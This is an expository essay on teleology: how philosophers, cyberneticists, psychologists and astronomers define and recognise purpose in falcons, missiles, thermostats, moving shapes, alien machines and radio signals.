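# Recognising purpose in systems unlike ourselves

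## What it means for a system to have a purpose

Teleology, from the Greek *telos* (end or goal), is the study of purposes, goals and functions. People first know purposes from their own wants, plans and tools, then apply the idea to animals, machines, organisations and sometimes the weather. Philosophers and scientists disagree about how widely it applies.

A falcon chasing a pigeon turns when the pigeon turns, and flies round any tree in its way. A heat-seeking missile likewise corrects its course each time the aircraft it is following changes direction. A rock that comes loose near the top of a hill also ends up somewhere predictable. It bounces off a few stumps and comes to rest at the foot.

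Most people would say that a falcon has a purpose and a rock rolling downhill has none, and would hesitate over a missile. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, compares the falcon with the missile and asks what they have in common. Both show persistence, meaning they correct for disturbances and return to their course. Both also show plasticity, meaning they can reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. The rock shows a little of each. It can reach the foot of the hill from many places on the slope, and a knock to one side does not stop it. But if it lodges behind a log, it stays there, and nothing in the rock works to free it.

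McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, accept that even very simple things are goal-directed to a small degree, including a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl and a hurricane over a warm ocean. They exclude a thrown ball because it does not return to its old path after the wind pushes it aside. On their account, called field theory, a goal-directed thing sits inside a larger physical structure that can steer it back wherever it wanders. For a bacterium this is a gradient of food in the water, and for the ball in the bowl it is gravity. A beetle is far more goal-directed than the ball because it contains many nested levels of such guidance and many separate systems running side by side.

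Aristotle already thought that seeking the ground was part of a rock's nature, according to *Life is teleology par excellence*, a (Roughly) Daily blog post about McShea and Babcock's ideas. Field theory is usually criticised as too permissive. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996, revised February 2026) reports the criticism that such a permissive account cannot make sense of purpose in living things. McShea and Babcock anticipate this objection and reply that anyone who limits goals to living things must also defend that limit, by explaining why goals appeared at the same moment as life. That is a fair demand, but meeting it would not by itself give the ball in the bowl a purpose of its own.

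Part of the disagreement is about words. McShea and Babcock point out that "teleological" has come to suggest that a thing does not work by mechanism, is alive, or has intentions, and sometimes all three. Two people who agree on every detail of how the missile works may still disagree about whether it has a purpose, if one takes "purpose" to mean a conscious plan and the other takes it to mean a steady tendency towards an outcome. But agreeing on definitions would not settle the whole disagreement. Biologists regularly write that organisms have goals, and *Goal attributions in biology* examines whether such statements are literally true. If they are not, they may be an anthropomorphic bias (a habit of reading human traits into other things) that science should drop, or a useful aid to research.

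### Purpose, goal-directed behaviour, function and intention

A purpose is an end that a system itself pursues, as opposed to a state it merely reaches or a use others make of it. Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour organised so that it tends to bring about a particular outcome. The cyberneticists of the 1940s, who studied control and feedback in animals and machines, thought that such behaviour was enough for purpose, but this is disputed. A function is what a part or an artefact is for. A conscious intention is an aim that someone is aware of having. These four are easy to confuse because they often occur together, as when a person uses a corkscrew to open a bottle.

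A clock can have a function without pursuing a goal. McShea and Babcock give the example of an old mechanical watch. When its mechanism falters and the hands fall behind, the watch doesn't correct itself and runs slow until somebody resets it. A modern watch that receives a signal from a phone corrects itself, so its behaviour is goal-directed with respect to showing the right time, although only the wearer has any use for the right time.

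Functions may depend on goals. Tugby's *Teleology* explores a theory on which something performs a function when it contributes to a goal of a larger system. The metal strip in a thermostat has the function of gauging temperature because this helps the thermostat keep the room steady, though the strip needs no goal of its own. A thing can also have a function it never performs, since a knife that never cuts anything is still for cutting. Some useful effects are accidents rather than functions, such as noses holding up spectacles.

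A bacterium swimming towards food is goal-directed without any conscious intention. The water resists it and its steering is poor, so it constantly strays from a straight line, but it recovers and on average moves to where the food is more concentrated. It can do this from any starting point in the gradient. McShea and Babcock note that the bacterium cannot literally "know" where it is going, though an observer will be tempted to say that it does.

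A person can also have an intention before acting on it. One of McShea and Babcock's examples is a person who decides to clear the pine cones from the front yard, stops for a snack, and then gets a text message about something more urgent. For a while, nothing the person does helps clear the yard, but the intention persists and they eventually act on it. They do not want to do the job and would rather be doing several other things. The intention results from the competition between these wants and the thought that the yard ought to be clean.

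An agreed example of goal-directed behaviour without purpose is harder to give, because anyone who equates the two will reject any example. The thermostat is the usual candidate. Tugby counts thermostats, house plants and perhaps even the water cycle as goal-directed systems, but does not think that scientists who describe functions mean that every such system is a purposeful agent.

### Whose purpose it is

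The missile raises a further difficulty because people built it and fire it. Its designers wanted a weapon that destroys aircraft, and the pilot who launches it may want to protect a convoy. Perhaps these are the only purposes involved, and the missile is just an elaborate tool, like a clock.

According to Tugby, the cyberneticists and their successors held that a system's goal depends on how the system is organised now, whatever its designer intended. They argued that the designer's intention is not necessary, because a system that came together by accident could still behave in a goal-directed way. Nor is it sufficient to fix the goal, because a designer could build a weapon that, against the designer's wishes, hunts down innocent people. These writers also wanted to explain goals in terms that do not already involve goals, and an intention is itself aimed at an end.

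The purpose a system's designers had in mind can differ from the purpose suggested by what the system responds to. Suppose a pilot releases a decoy flare, and a heat-seeking missile aimed at the aircraft turns and hits the flare instead. The missile has failed to do what its designers wanted, but its guidance system responds to heat, so it has arguably done exactly what it always does. Saying that the missile's purpose was to hit the aircraft borrows the designers' purpose. Anyone who claims that this was the missile's own purpose needs some other reason for choosing the aircraft over the flare.

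A clock has only its user's purpose, but a living thing can serve a person's purpose while pursuing its own. A falconer may fly a falcon to keep pigeons off a runway while the falcon hunts for food. Both purposes are real, and knowing the falconer's would not reveal the falcon's.

### Strange ends and strange bearers

A purpose can aim at something very different from what humans usually want. Imagine a neighbour who spends every evening and most of their salary keeping the number of doors in the street even. Apart from this bizarre goal, the neighbour is an ordinary human being who plans, gets annoyed and buys tools.

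A purpose can also be far from human ones in form, when the thing that is supposed to have it is not a familiar kind of agent. It might be an ant colony, which has no single brain, or a machine with no recognisable wants. A more extreme case is a hurricane, which McShea and Babcock describe as steadying itself after disturbances and producing its own internal parts, such as the eye and the wall of cloud around it, which help the air to flow and so keep the storm going. If the hurricane has a purpose, it is easy to state that the purpose is to keep itself going, but people doubt that a hurricane is the sort of thing that can have purposes.

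A system can pursue a familiar end in a strange way, or a strange end in a familiar way. A dung beetle uses the Milky Way as a fixed mark to roll its ball of dung in a straight line away from the pile. People don't carry food home like this, but the beetle's end, getting food away from thieves, is familiar. A future machine might be strange in both ways at once. The two kinds of strangeness also cause different practical problems, because an observer can see that the neighbour is up to something and may have no idea what, but can describe the hurricane's outcome in detail and still doubt that anything is pursuing it.

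### What makes it true, and how anyone could tell

The question of what makes it true that a system has a purpose is easily confused with the question of how anyone could find out whether it has one.

On the factual question, a system might have a purpose because of how it behaves, how it is organised inside, or its history. Many philosophers of biology give the historical answer, holding that a heart is for pumping because hearts were selected for pumping. Tugby takes seriously a further possibility, that being directed at an end is a real property of some complex systems, which no description of their behaviour can replace. On that view, the falcon would chase a pigeon if one appeared because it is directed at catching prey, and not the other way round.

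The choice between these answers affects whether observing a system's behaviour is enough to establish its purpose. Suppose that a heap of scrap fell together by chance into a working missile. It would have the same goal as a factory-built missile if goals depend on present organisation, but no goal if they require a history of selection or design. Two people could therefore agree about every turn of its flight and still disagree about its purpose, and more film of the flight would not help them. If purpose is only a pattern of behaviour, however, enough observation would settle the question.

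The classic positions on purpose in nature differ in which of the two questions they address. In *Physics, Book 2*, Aristotle answered the one about the facts. He held that swallows make nests and spiders make webs for an end, though neither deliberates, and that plants send their roots down for nourishment. He called such an end a final cause and thought that a full explanation of a thing should include it. For Aristotle, the end belongs to the living thing itself, whereas Plato had traced purpose in nature to a divine craftsman outside it.

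According to *Teleology*, a short history of the idea from Wolfram Science, David Hume claimed in the mid-1700s that people have no basis for ascribing purposes to any natural system. If he was right, watching a falcon more closely will not give us grounds for saying it has a purpose.

Kant argues in *Critique of Judgment §§75-77* that we can make sense of an organism only by thinking of it as if it were the product of an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* gives the example of a tree, whose leaves and trunk keep each other alive. Kant says we do not observe such purposes in nature but "merely add this concept to nature's products in our thought" as a guide for judgement, and that a different kind of understanding might find mechanism alone sufficient.

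If Kant is right, the fact that people cannot help seeing a purpose in something is evidence about people and doesn't settle whether the purpose is there. This is at least as true of a missile or a colony as of a tree.

### Detecting a purpose and identifying it

Recognising a system's purpose involves detecting it, which means establishing that the system has one, and identifying it, which means saying what it is. An observer may detect a purpose without being able to identify it.

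Tugby discusses an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, and no mouse comes out. Hardly anyone would doubt that the cat is after something, but the crouching alone does not show that it is after a mouse rather than, say, a bird. Asking what the cat would do if things were different does not settle the question, because an animal would pursue more things if it had the chance than it is pursuing now. The cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, but it would also go after a bowl of cream if someone put one down nearby, even though it was not crouching there for cream.

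Regular results can mislead too. Tugby discusses another case, from the philosopher Douglas Ehring, in which a bird of prey attacks to kill but systematically misses slightly, so it usually only wounds its prey. The bird is plainly hunting, but someone who judged its goal by the usual outcome of its attacks would conclude that it aimed to wound, however many attacks they watched.

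## Purpose defined by behaviour

The cat at the mousehole shows how little a short stretch of behaviour can reveal, but behaviour is often all that an observer of an unfamiliar system has. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow, tried to define purpose almost entirely by behaviour. Wiener and Bigelow had been working on a wartime device to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it, and such machines seemed to have goals in much the way that hunting animals do.

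### The 1943 classification

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" begins with an object and its surroundings. An input is any outside event that changes the object, and an output is any change that the object produces in its surroundings. Behaviour is any change in the object relative to its surroundings that is detectable from outside. These definitions deliberately leave out what the object is made of and how its parts fit together, so the same method can be used to study a torpedo and a cat.

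Nearly everything behaves in this sense, so they divide behaviour in several steps, starting with energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for its output, and passive if the energy comes from outside. A thrown object is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which steers but takes its energy from the air. Only active behaviour can count as purposeful. This is odd, because a vulture soaring in search of a carcass seems just as purposeful as one that flaps its wings.

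They then divide active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. A roulette wheel is designed to move without purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. Someone may use a gun for a purpose, but it can also fire at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how it works. But they call a torpedo that seeks its target "intrinsically purposeful".

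Purposeful behaviour can occur with or without feedback. An amplifier has positive feedback when it returns part of its output as input and so strengthens the signal. The kind that matters here is negative feedback, in which the object's distance from its goal controls what it does next, and signals from the goal restrain movements that would overshoot. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but has no feedback while it is under way, because the movement is over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles.

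Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. They thought teleology had a bad name because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. Feedback does not require this. A homing torpedo, for example, turns in response to a signal it is receiving now, not because of the explosion to come.

Feedback can also go wrong. A machine chasing a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal from the other side, and swing back too far, overshooting by more each time until it misses the light. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings further and further until the water spills. Based on this comparison, the paper suggests that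 the cerebellum's main job is to control this kind of feedback.

Finally, feedback behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba simply follows what it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be. The cat predicts one path, but a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict two, the target's and the stone's, and archery requires still more prediction. A bloodhound following a trail predicts nothing, because it can learn only about distance from smell.

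### What "may be interpreted" leaves open

These later divisions grade how elaborate a pursuit is, but whether something is a pursuit at all depends on the definition of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For the torpedo, this would be contact with a ship.

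The words "may be interpreted" bring an interpreter into what was meant to be a description of the object. A frightened sailor may interpret a storm as chasing the ship, so if any interpretation counts, the storm has a purpose. If only correct interpretations count, something other than the interpretation must make them correct, and the definition does not specify what that is.

Rosenblueth and colleagues saw part of this problem and admitted that their definition was vague. They defended the concept by appealing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water chooses that purpose, and the muscle contractions follow automatically. The researchers held that purpose here is a physiological fact rather than a matter of interpretation. They argued that an experimenter who stimulates the motor areas of the brain activates the pathways to the muscles but not a purpose.

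This is plausible for people, but it departs from their own method. An arm moved by an electrode might look the same to an observer as an arm moved by its owner. The difference is inside the person, and the behavioural method excludes what happens there. The argument also gives no reason to ascribe a purpose to a torpedo, which performs no voluntary acts.

One example in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also seems inconsistent with the rest of the paper. The paper classes a machine as purposeful but without feedback if someone has set it to strike a shining object, even though the machine cannot detect light. It is hard to see how this differs from a gun clamped in position and aimed at a lamp, yet the paper has just denied that a gun has a purpose of its own.

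### Taylor's objections

Taylor (1950), a philosopher at Brown University, objected to nearly everything in the proposal in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. He noticed that its definition of behaviour covers a motionless object with other things moving around it. A lamp post in a busy street would be behaving, since its position changes relative to the cars. This is correct but barely weakens the proposal, because the lamp post supplies no energy, so its behaviour is passive and the question of purpose doesn't arise.

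Taylor's objection to "correlation" is more damaging. The 1943 paper uses the word once and does not define it, so Taylor takes it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. In that sense, almost any process ends in a correlation with something. A car that runs out of petrol, for example, has supplied its own energy and stops at a definite distance from the nearest tree. Under the definition, stopping there is as much the car's goal as hitting a ship is the torpedo's, and only people's interpretation distinguishes the two cases.

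In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied to Taylor with the example of a car that follows a man along a road, plainly trying to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis whether the car is driven by a human being or by mechanical sense organs and controls, a question quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback devices. They also complained that Taylor had attacked their view of purpose without offering another.

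The man in the road can predict the car's next turn equally well either way. The example therefore supports the idea that behaviour can be good evidence of a goal, but it does not show that having a goal is nothing more than behaving in this way. It also leaves open whether the goal belongs to the car or to whoever built its controls. It does not help with the car that stopped near a tree, because Rosenblueth and Wiener chose a case in which the goal is obvious.

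In a rejoinder, Taylor accepted that the reply had cleared up some difficulties and that he should have given his own view, but he denied that leaving it out had weakened his criticisms. He was right about that, since you can show that a definition fails without having a better one. Taylor suspected that people can identify the goal of a lifeless thing only by tacitly referring to human purposes. He also observed that people can tell what they are trying to do without watching their own behaviour.

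Taylor's alternative involved belief and desire. He used "belief" broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also pointed out that the cybernetic idea was not new. Perry had reviewed a very similar one in 1917, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, including the thermostat example. Perry's own provisional definition was that an action is purposeful when it is determined by its agreement with what the agent expects.

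Beliefs and expectations explain human purposes better than a correlation with a ship does. But they make it harder to recognise purpose in an unfamiliar organism, because an observer who can see where the organism goes may not know whether it believes anything.

Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives defenders of the 1943 definition good reasons not to accept Taylor's suspicion and say that a system has a goal only relative to some human interest in it. There are probably living things that nobody will ever discover, and they have goals even though no human takes an interest in them. Nor does caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl give the marble a goal.

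### Persistence and plasticity

In the 1950s and 1960s, Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel looked for tests of goal-directed behaviour that would not depend on an interpreter. They relied on persistence and plasticity, the two features that the falcon and the missile share. Tugby defines a system as plastic if it reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates, at least within a certain range, for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome.

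Nagel's example was the proportion of water in human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When a person drinks or sweats, both rates change until the proportion is close to 90 per cent again.

The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* lists similar rules for living things from the biologist E. S. Russell. One is that the end state is more constant than the method of reaching it. Another is that activity normally stops when the animal reaches its goal, so a rat that has eaten enough of a particular food eats no more of it until the need returns.

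Suppose that somebody disturbs a marble in a bowl, a thermostat set to 20°C and a hungry rat near some food in the same ways:

| Disturbance | Marble | Thermostat | Rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start it somewhere else | Rolls to the bottom from any point on the side | Warms the room from 5°C or from 15°C | Finds the food from any corner |
| Knock it off course | Rolls back after a flick | Keeps the heating on longer after a draught | Turns back after someone carries it away |
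| Block its usual route | Stops against a lump of clay | Goes on calling for heat if the boiler fails | Goes round, climbs over or digs |
| Move the goal | Rolls to the new lowest point when the bowl tilts | Works towards the new setting | Follows the smell to the new place |
| Let it reach the goal | Stays at the bottom | Turns the heating off | Stops eating when full |

The rat does best, but the marble does almost as well as the thermostat. Only the blocked route clearly separates the rat from the other two, because the rat can change its method, whereas the thermostat has only one way to warm a room and keeps using it. The definition of plasticity requires only different starting positions *or* different paths, so the marble qualifies by its starting positions alone.

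The criteria also miss some clear cases of purpose. The philosopher Samir Okasha points out in *Goal attributions in biology* that people often pursue a goal briefly, then drop it. Someone might try a shop door, find it locked and go home. They wanted to get in, even though their attempt was neither persistent nor plastic.

### Marbles and pendulums

Many physical systems return to rest or to a steady motion after a disturbance, so they meet the criteria of persistence and plasticity, as the marble does. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. McShea and Babcock are willing to call the marble slightly goal-directed. Nagel was not, because the term would no longer distinguish anything if nearly every process had a goal.

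Nagel therefore added a condition about independence. When a flick sends the marble up the side of the bowl, the laws of physics link the distance it has moved to the force that brings it back. A steam engine with a Watt governor seems different. The governor's spinning arms spread outwards as the engine speeds up, which reduces the steam supply. With the governor disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Nagel concluded that the engine's balance comes from how the system is put together, not from laws of nature alone.

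Bedau replies that the marble's return also depends on how the system is put together. If someone smashes the bowl, nothing brings the marble back.

Other repairs fail in a similar way. If a goal-directed system must have at least two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the band's length while gravity pulls on the weight. If it must have two independent forces that restore its course, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes Nagel's example of water in the blood, since the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other. Bedau also imagines a pendulum whose rubber band changes length with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. This pendulum has no goal, even though its causes are very complicated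 and indirect.

The 1943 division between active and passive behaviour would have excluded the plain marble, which supplies no energy of its own. But it also excludes the soaring vulture, and it would not exclude a pendulum with a battery and an electromagnet. The six failed repairs Bedau goes through show that making a pendulum more complicated does not bring it closer to having a goal, though they do not prove that every repair must fail.

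Bedau thinks value is part of what is missing, since the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl does no good to anything. Suppose a creature kept its balance using an organ that contained a marble in a bowl. The marble would move exactly as before, but its movement would now serve the creature's goal. A film of the marble alone would then not be enough to tell whether it was part of a goal-directed system.

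But value alone cannot define purpose. The neighbour who spends a salary on keeping the number of doors even has a purpose, although it seems to do nobody any good. An observer would also need to know what was good for an unfamiliar organism before using this test on it.

### Searching for something that is not there

A salmon may swim home towards a stream that has dried up, and an expedition may spend years looking for a city that never existed. Both seem purposeful, but under the 1943 definition a goal is a correlation with another object or event. Here the other object is missing, so it cannot send the signals that feedback requires. Okasha uses the salmon to argue that feedback alone cannot define goal-directedness.

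Persistence and plasticity do not solve the problem as they stand, because they concern an outcome that the system reaches. The expedition may go round mountains and replace its lost boats, but it never reaches the city. It would be absurd to say its goal was whatever happened at the end, such as running out of food and going home.

One solution might be to ascribe to this salmon the goal of reaching its stream because earlier salmon have reached theirs. Tugby discusses the objection that such "trial and success" theories cannot deal with goals that are rarely or never reached. A badly adjusted machine, for example, may overshoot its target every time, leaving no successes from which to infer its goal.

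Another approach is to ask what the system would do if the object were there. This works fairly well for the salmon, which would presumably enter the stream if the water came back. But it gives an animal too many goals, as the example of the cat and the cream showed. For some searches, the question also hardly makes sense. Someone might spend a lifetime looking for the largest prime number. No such number could exist, so we cannot say what this person would do on finding it. Their purpose is still easy to identify, because they can tell us what it is.

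Okasha suggests looking for an inner state that represents the goal instead of defining goals by behaviour. A system could compare this state with its actual situation and act to reduce the difference. The representation need not be conscious. A salmon could still represent its goal after its stream had dried up, and a marble represents no goal, so the proposal deals with both difficulties. It might even count the thermostat as having a goal, because a thermostat compares its setting with the temperature of the room. The tadpole is a harder case, because its genes would have to represent the adult frog, and it is controversial whether genes represent anything in this way.

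The biologist Ernst Mayr held that an evolved program, written mainly in the genes, guides a goal-directed process and encodes its goal. Nagel objected that people recognise such processes without ever seeing a program, so their judgement must rest on behaviour. Okasha doubts that such a program exists, but replies that Nagel confused how people recognise a goal with what makes something a goal. A doctor, for example, can recognise measles from a rash without thinking that measles is a rash.

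Examining a system's internal states may not remove the need for an interpreter either. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine attempts to find the goals of artificial agents from their behaviour and from their internal states. They find problems with both and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, a better definition could not simply replace the phrase "may be interpreted".

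### From goals to functions and back

Philosophers of biology discussed goals and functions together until late in the twentieth century, when they mostly dropped goals. Okasha gives several reasons. Cybernetics became less prominent, and attempts to define goal-directedness had run into trouble. Biologists also often talk about functions but seldom use the term "goal-directed", so philosophers who wanted to explain the language of science turned to functions. A thing can also have a function without doing anything. It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. And if a part's function comes from its history of selection, the part can have that function even if it sometimes fails to perform it.

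However, functions cannot fully replace goals in predicting behaviour. Some freshwater plankton move up and down over the course of a day. The philosopher Larry Wright said that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, which experiments with artificial lights can show, and that the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the function is more likely to be avoiding predators. On either account, someone who knew only the function might not expect the plankton to move away from a harmless lamp.

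Some biologists also still explain behaviour in terms of goals, and philosophers have begun to do so again. Piping plovers pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near, and some researchers say the plover wants to lead the predator away from its young. Evolutionary biologists say that female rats kill malformed offspring because the rats know these offspring will not survive and do not want to waste resources on them.

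Okasha sees no reason to dismiss all explanations like the one for the plover's behaviour as anthropomorphism, because if inner representations cause much human behaviour, they may well cause some animal behaviour too. But he is less sure about the wider class of things that Nagel and Mayr called goal-directed. Unless its members share some inner mechanism, a growing tadpole and a salmon swimming home may have little in common except that both seem to people to be trying to get somewhere.

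## Judging purpose by appearance: moving shapes, artefacts and signals

Many things seem to be trying to get somewhere when they have no purpose. Psychologists have studied which features of a movement lead people to see a purpose in it, and how easily those features mislead them. Archaeologists and astronomers face a harder version of this problem because they often have only something that may have been produced on purpose, such as a ring of stones or a radio signal.

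### Triangles that seem to fight

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) used a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes like a door. They made the film by moving cardboard cutouts slightly between exposures.

A first group of 34 women students was asked only to write down what happened in the film. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, but even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In one of these, a man expects to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

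Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36, to treat the shapes as people and then asked them ten questions. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. Thirty-three said the disc went into the "house" to hide or protect itself. Half said the triangles were two men fighting over a woman, and 11 said the fight started because the large triangle was a bully.

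A third group, of 44, had the same instruction but saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, though their stories had little in common. One was about a prisoner escaping from an executioner, another about parents quarrelling over a child, and another about a man struggling with Evil and Fate.

Heider and Simmel also tried to work out which cues produced these impressions. When the large triangle moves up to the small one and stops, and the small one moves off in the same direction, viewers see a blow. If the film runs backwards, they see the small triangle hit the large one. Viewers treat a shape that moves by itself as a person, but not the door, which moves only when something is touching it.

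Movement alone is often not enough to identify a motive. When two animals run in single file through high grass, a dog behind a rabbit seems to be chasing it, but a small rabbit behind a big one seems to be following. Similarly, because the triangles were fighting as the disc went in, viewers thought the disc was hiding.

The cardboard shapes had no purposes, so all these judgements were false alarms. But Heider and Simmel had arranged the movements and described them as fighting and chasing, so viewers who agreed about the story may have recovered part of a real plan and wrongly attributed it to the shapes. The reversed film is a better test because nobody had composed the stories that people found in it. Its viewers had been told to see people, so their answers do not show how readily anyone does so unprompted. They do show that people who confidently see purposes can disagree completely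 about what those purposes are. Agreement does not prove much either, since nearly everyone agreed about why the disc went indoors, even though it had no motive.

### Efficient movement

Infants seem to use a more specific cue. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reports a habituation study, in which researchers repeat a scene until an infant loses interest and then change it. If the infant looks longer at one change than at another, the researchers infer that the infant expected that change less.

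*Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal* (Premack and Premack, 1997) gives a simplified account of the design. One group of infants saw a small circle jump over a barrier and touch a large circle. A control group saw the same jump without the barrier. Both groups then saw scenes without a barrier, in which the small circle either went straight to the large one or jumped as before. The infants who had seen the barrier looked longer at the jump, even though they had watched it many times and the straight path was new. The control group looked equally long at both.

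Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, report that nine-month-olds also responded in this way. Biro and colleagues think that infants relate an action to a possible end state and to the physical obstacles, and treat it as goal-directed if it is the most efficient way available to reach that end. This does not require infants to know anything about minds, and Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, suggest that infants can ascribe goals without ascribing beliefs or desires.

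Other researchers thought that infants first have to recognise a human being, or at least something that moves by itself. Some evidence suggests that human features play a special role. Biro and colleagues describe experiments by Amanda Woodward in which a hand repeatedly grasped one of two toys. When the toys swapped places, six- and nine-month-olds looked longer if the hand reached for the other toy than if it followed the first toy to its new place. They showed no such preference when a rod or a mechanical claw reached for the toys. But in a later study, infants of five and a half months ascribed a goal to a box that moved by itself.

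In three habituation experiments, Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) tested whether infants need to see something move by itself before they attribute a goal to it. They concluded in *Goal attribution without agency cues* that infants do not at first attribute goals only to people, animals or agents. Biro and colleagues found that infants soon come to expect goals mainly from things that move by themselves.

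Premack and Premack accept that the infants ascribed a goal to the circle, but deny that the infants judged it to be rational. They argue that taking the shortest path shows only that something can control its movements. A ball might jump higher than it needs to, or turn two somersaults on the way, and still be heading for the other ball. Premack and Premack also object that if only rational things could have intentions, there could be no irrational agents.

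Their examples show that a test based on efficiency would miss some real purposes. It would also attribute purpose to things that have none. A stream that bends round a boulder runs straight once somebody removes the boulder, as the infants expected the circle to do. Efficient movement is probably a good guide to purpose in a nursery, where most things that go round obstacles are people and pets.

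### Old stones and radio signals

Even when we know that people made something, its appearance may not reveal what they meant by it. In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram gives the example of Stonehenge, where it is unclear which features the builders intended. He also thinks it almost impossible to tell whether a splash of paint in abstract art is purposeful without knowing its cultural background. In both cases, we already know that people with purposes were at work, and we learn little more about those purposes from the object.

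Döbler and Carbon (2024), in *Inferring their minds and analysing our beliefs*, describe the search for extraterrestrial life as looking for something done by somebody. They quote the astronomer Sofia Sheikh's definition of a technosignature (a detectable trace of technology) as resulting from "goal-directed, intentional manufacture". Under this definition, calling a signal a technosignature already presupposes a purpose, so an astronomer cannot first establish that it is one and then infer a purpose from that.

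People have also suspected purpose in natural radio signals. According to Wolfram, when people picked up complex signals of non-human origin in the early 1900s, they at first thought the signals came from extraterrestrials. They actually came from the Earth's magnetosphere, the region that its magnetic field dominates. When astronomers discovered pulsars in the 1960s, they briefly suspected that the intense, highly regular signals were artificial, but soon realised that rapidly rotating neutron stars could produce them.

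A newspaper report from August 1968, *Pulsars Not Signals From "Little Green Men"*, explains why one scientist, Dr Moffet, rejected the idea. Moffet said that anyone announcing their existence to other worlds would choose a narrow band near the frequency that hydrogen emits, because others would be listening there, and would switch the signal on and off with a period based on pi or some other number known to all. Pulsars do neither, which suggests that they are not beacons of the kind a human astronomer would build, but doesn't exclude some other purpose. Neutron stars are better evidence against a builder, because they explain the pulses without one.

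A signal with a purpose can also lack regularity. Wolfram points out that any regularity in a message is a redundancy, which the sender could remove by compressing it. Efficient messages between extraterrestrials would therefore look random to us. Only a beacon meant for strangers has to contain a pattern that they can detect. An astronomer who listens for regular signals may pick up pulsars but miss the messages extraterrestrials send each other.

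### A machine on another planet

In a thought experiment from 2008, an explorer lands on an alien planet and finds a machine of gleaming metal. Large currents flow through its superconducting cables, and dozens of perfectly meshed gears turn. The explorer has no idea what the machine is for, but it still seems obvious that somebody designed it.

The argument for trusting this impression is that the explorer recognises solutions to smaller problems that arise in pursuing many different goals. Gears transmit force, while most randomly shaped pieces of metal would jam or fly apart. Hard metal keeps its shape, which is useful to anyone whose aims stay much the same from day to day. The argument assumes that the aliens' goals have some order. If their goals changed at random from moment to moment, nobody could tell their actions from noise.

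Critics replied that the explorer has only noticed something that would not occur naturally on Earth. Salt crystals normally form cubes, so a salt crystal in the shape of a perfect dodecahedron would be strong evidence that somebody had shaped it. An exact description of a heap of mud would be far longer than one of the crystal, but the heap is not evidence that somebody shaped it. The crystal is suspicious because we know how salt behaves, and the explorer has no such knowledge of the new planet. Evolution has also produced gears and electrical conductors without a designer.

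The critics are right that the explorer has to compare the possibility that a designer made this object with the possibility that something on this planet produces such objects without a designer. The meshed gears are evidence of design only to the extent that the second possibility is unlikely. But the argument from smaller problems does explain how somebody could detect a purpose without identifying it. The explorer could work out that a shaft carries force from one end of the machine to the other and never learn why anyone wanted it there. Any purpose found this way might also belong to the builders rather than to the machine.

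In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1985) argued that we should expect aliens to solve problems in familiar ways. All problem-solvers have limited space, time and materials. A concept of objects helps them manage space and materials, and a concept of goals helps them manage time, so he expected aliens to have both.

Minsky also argued that some ideas have no simple alternatives. With a student, Daniel Bobrow, he examined the first few thousand of the simplest Turing machines, which are idealised computers that follow a short list of rules. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating themselves. All the machines that did anything interesting did a form of counting, in which they kept making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky concluded that any mind evolving by a search through simple processes would come across exactly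 the same arithmetic as ours.

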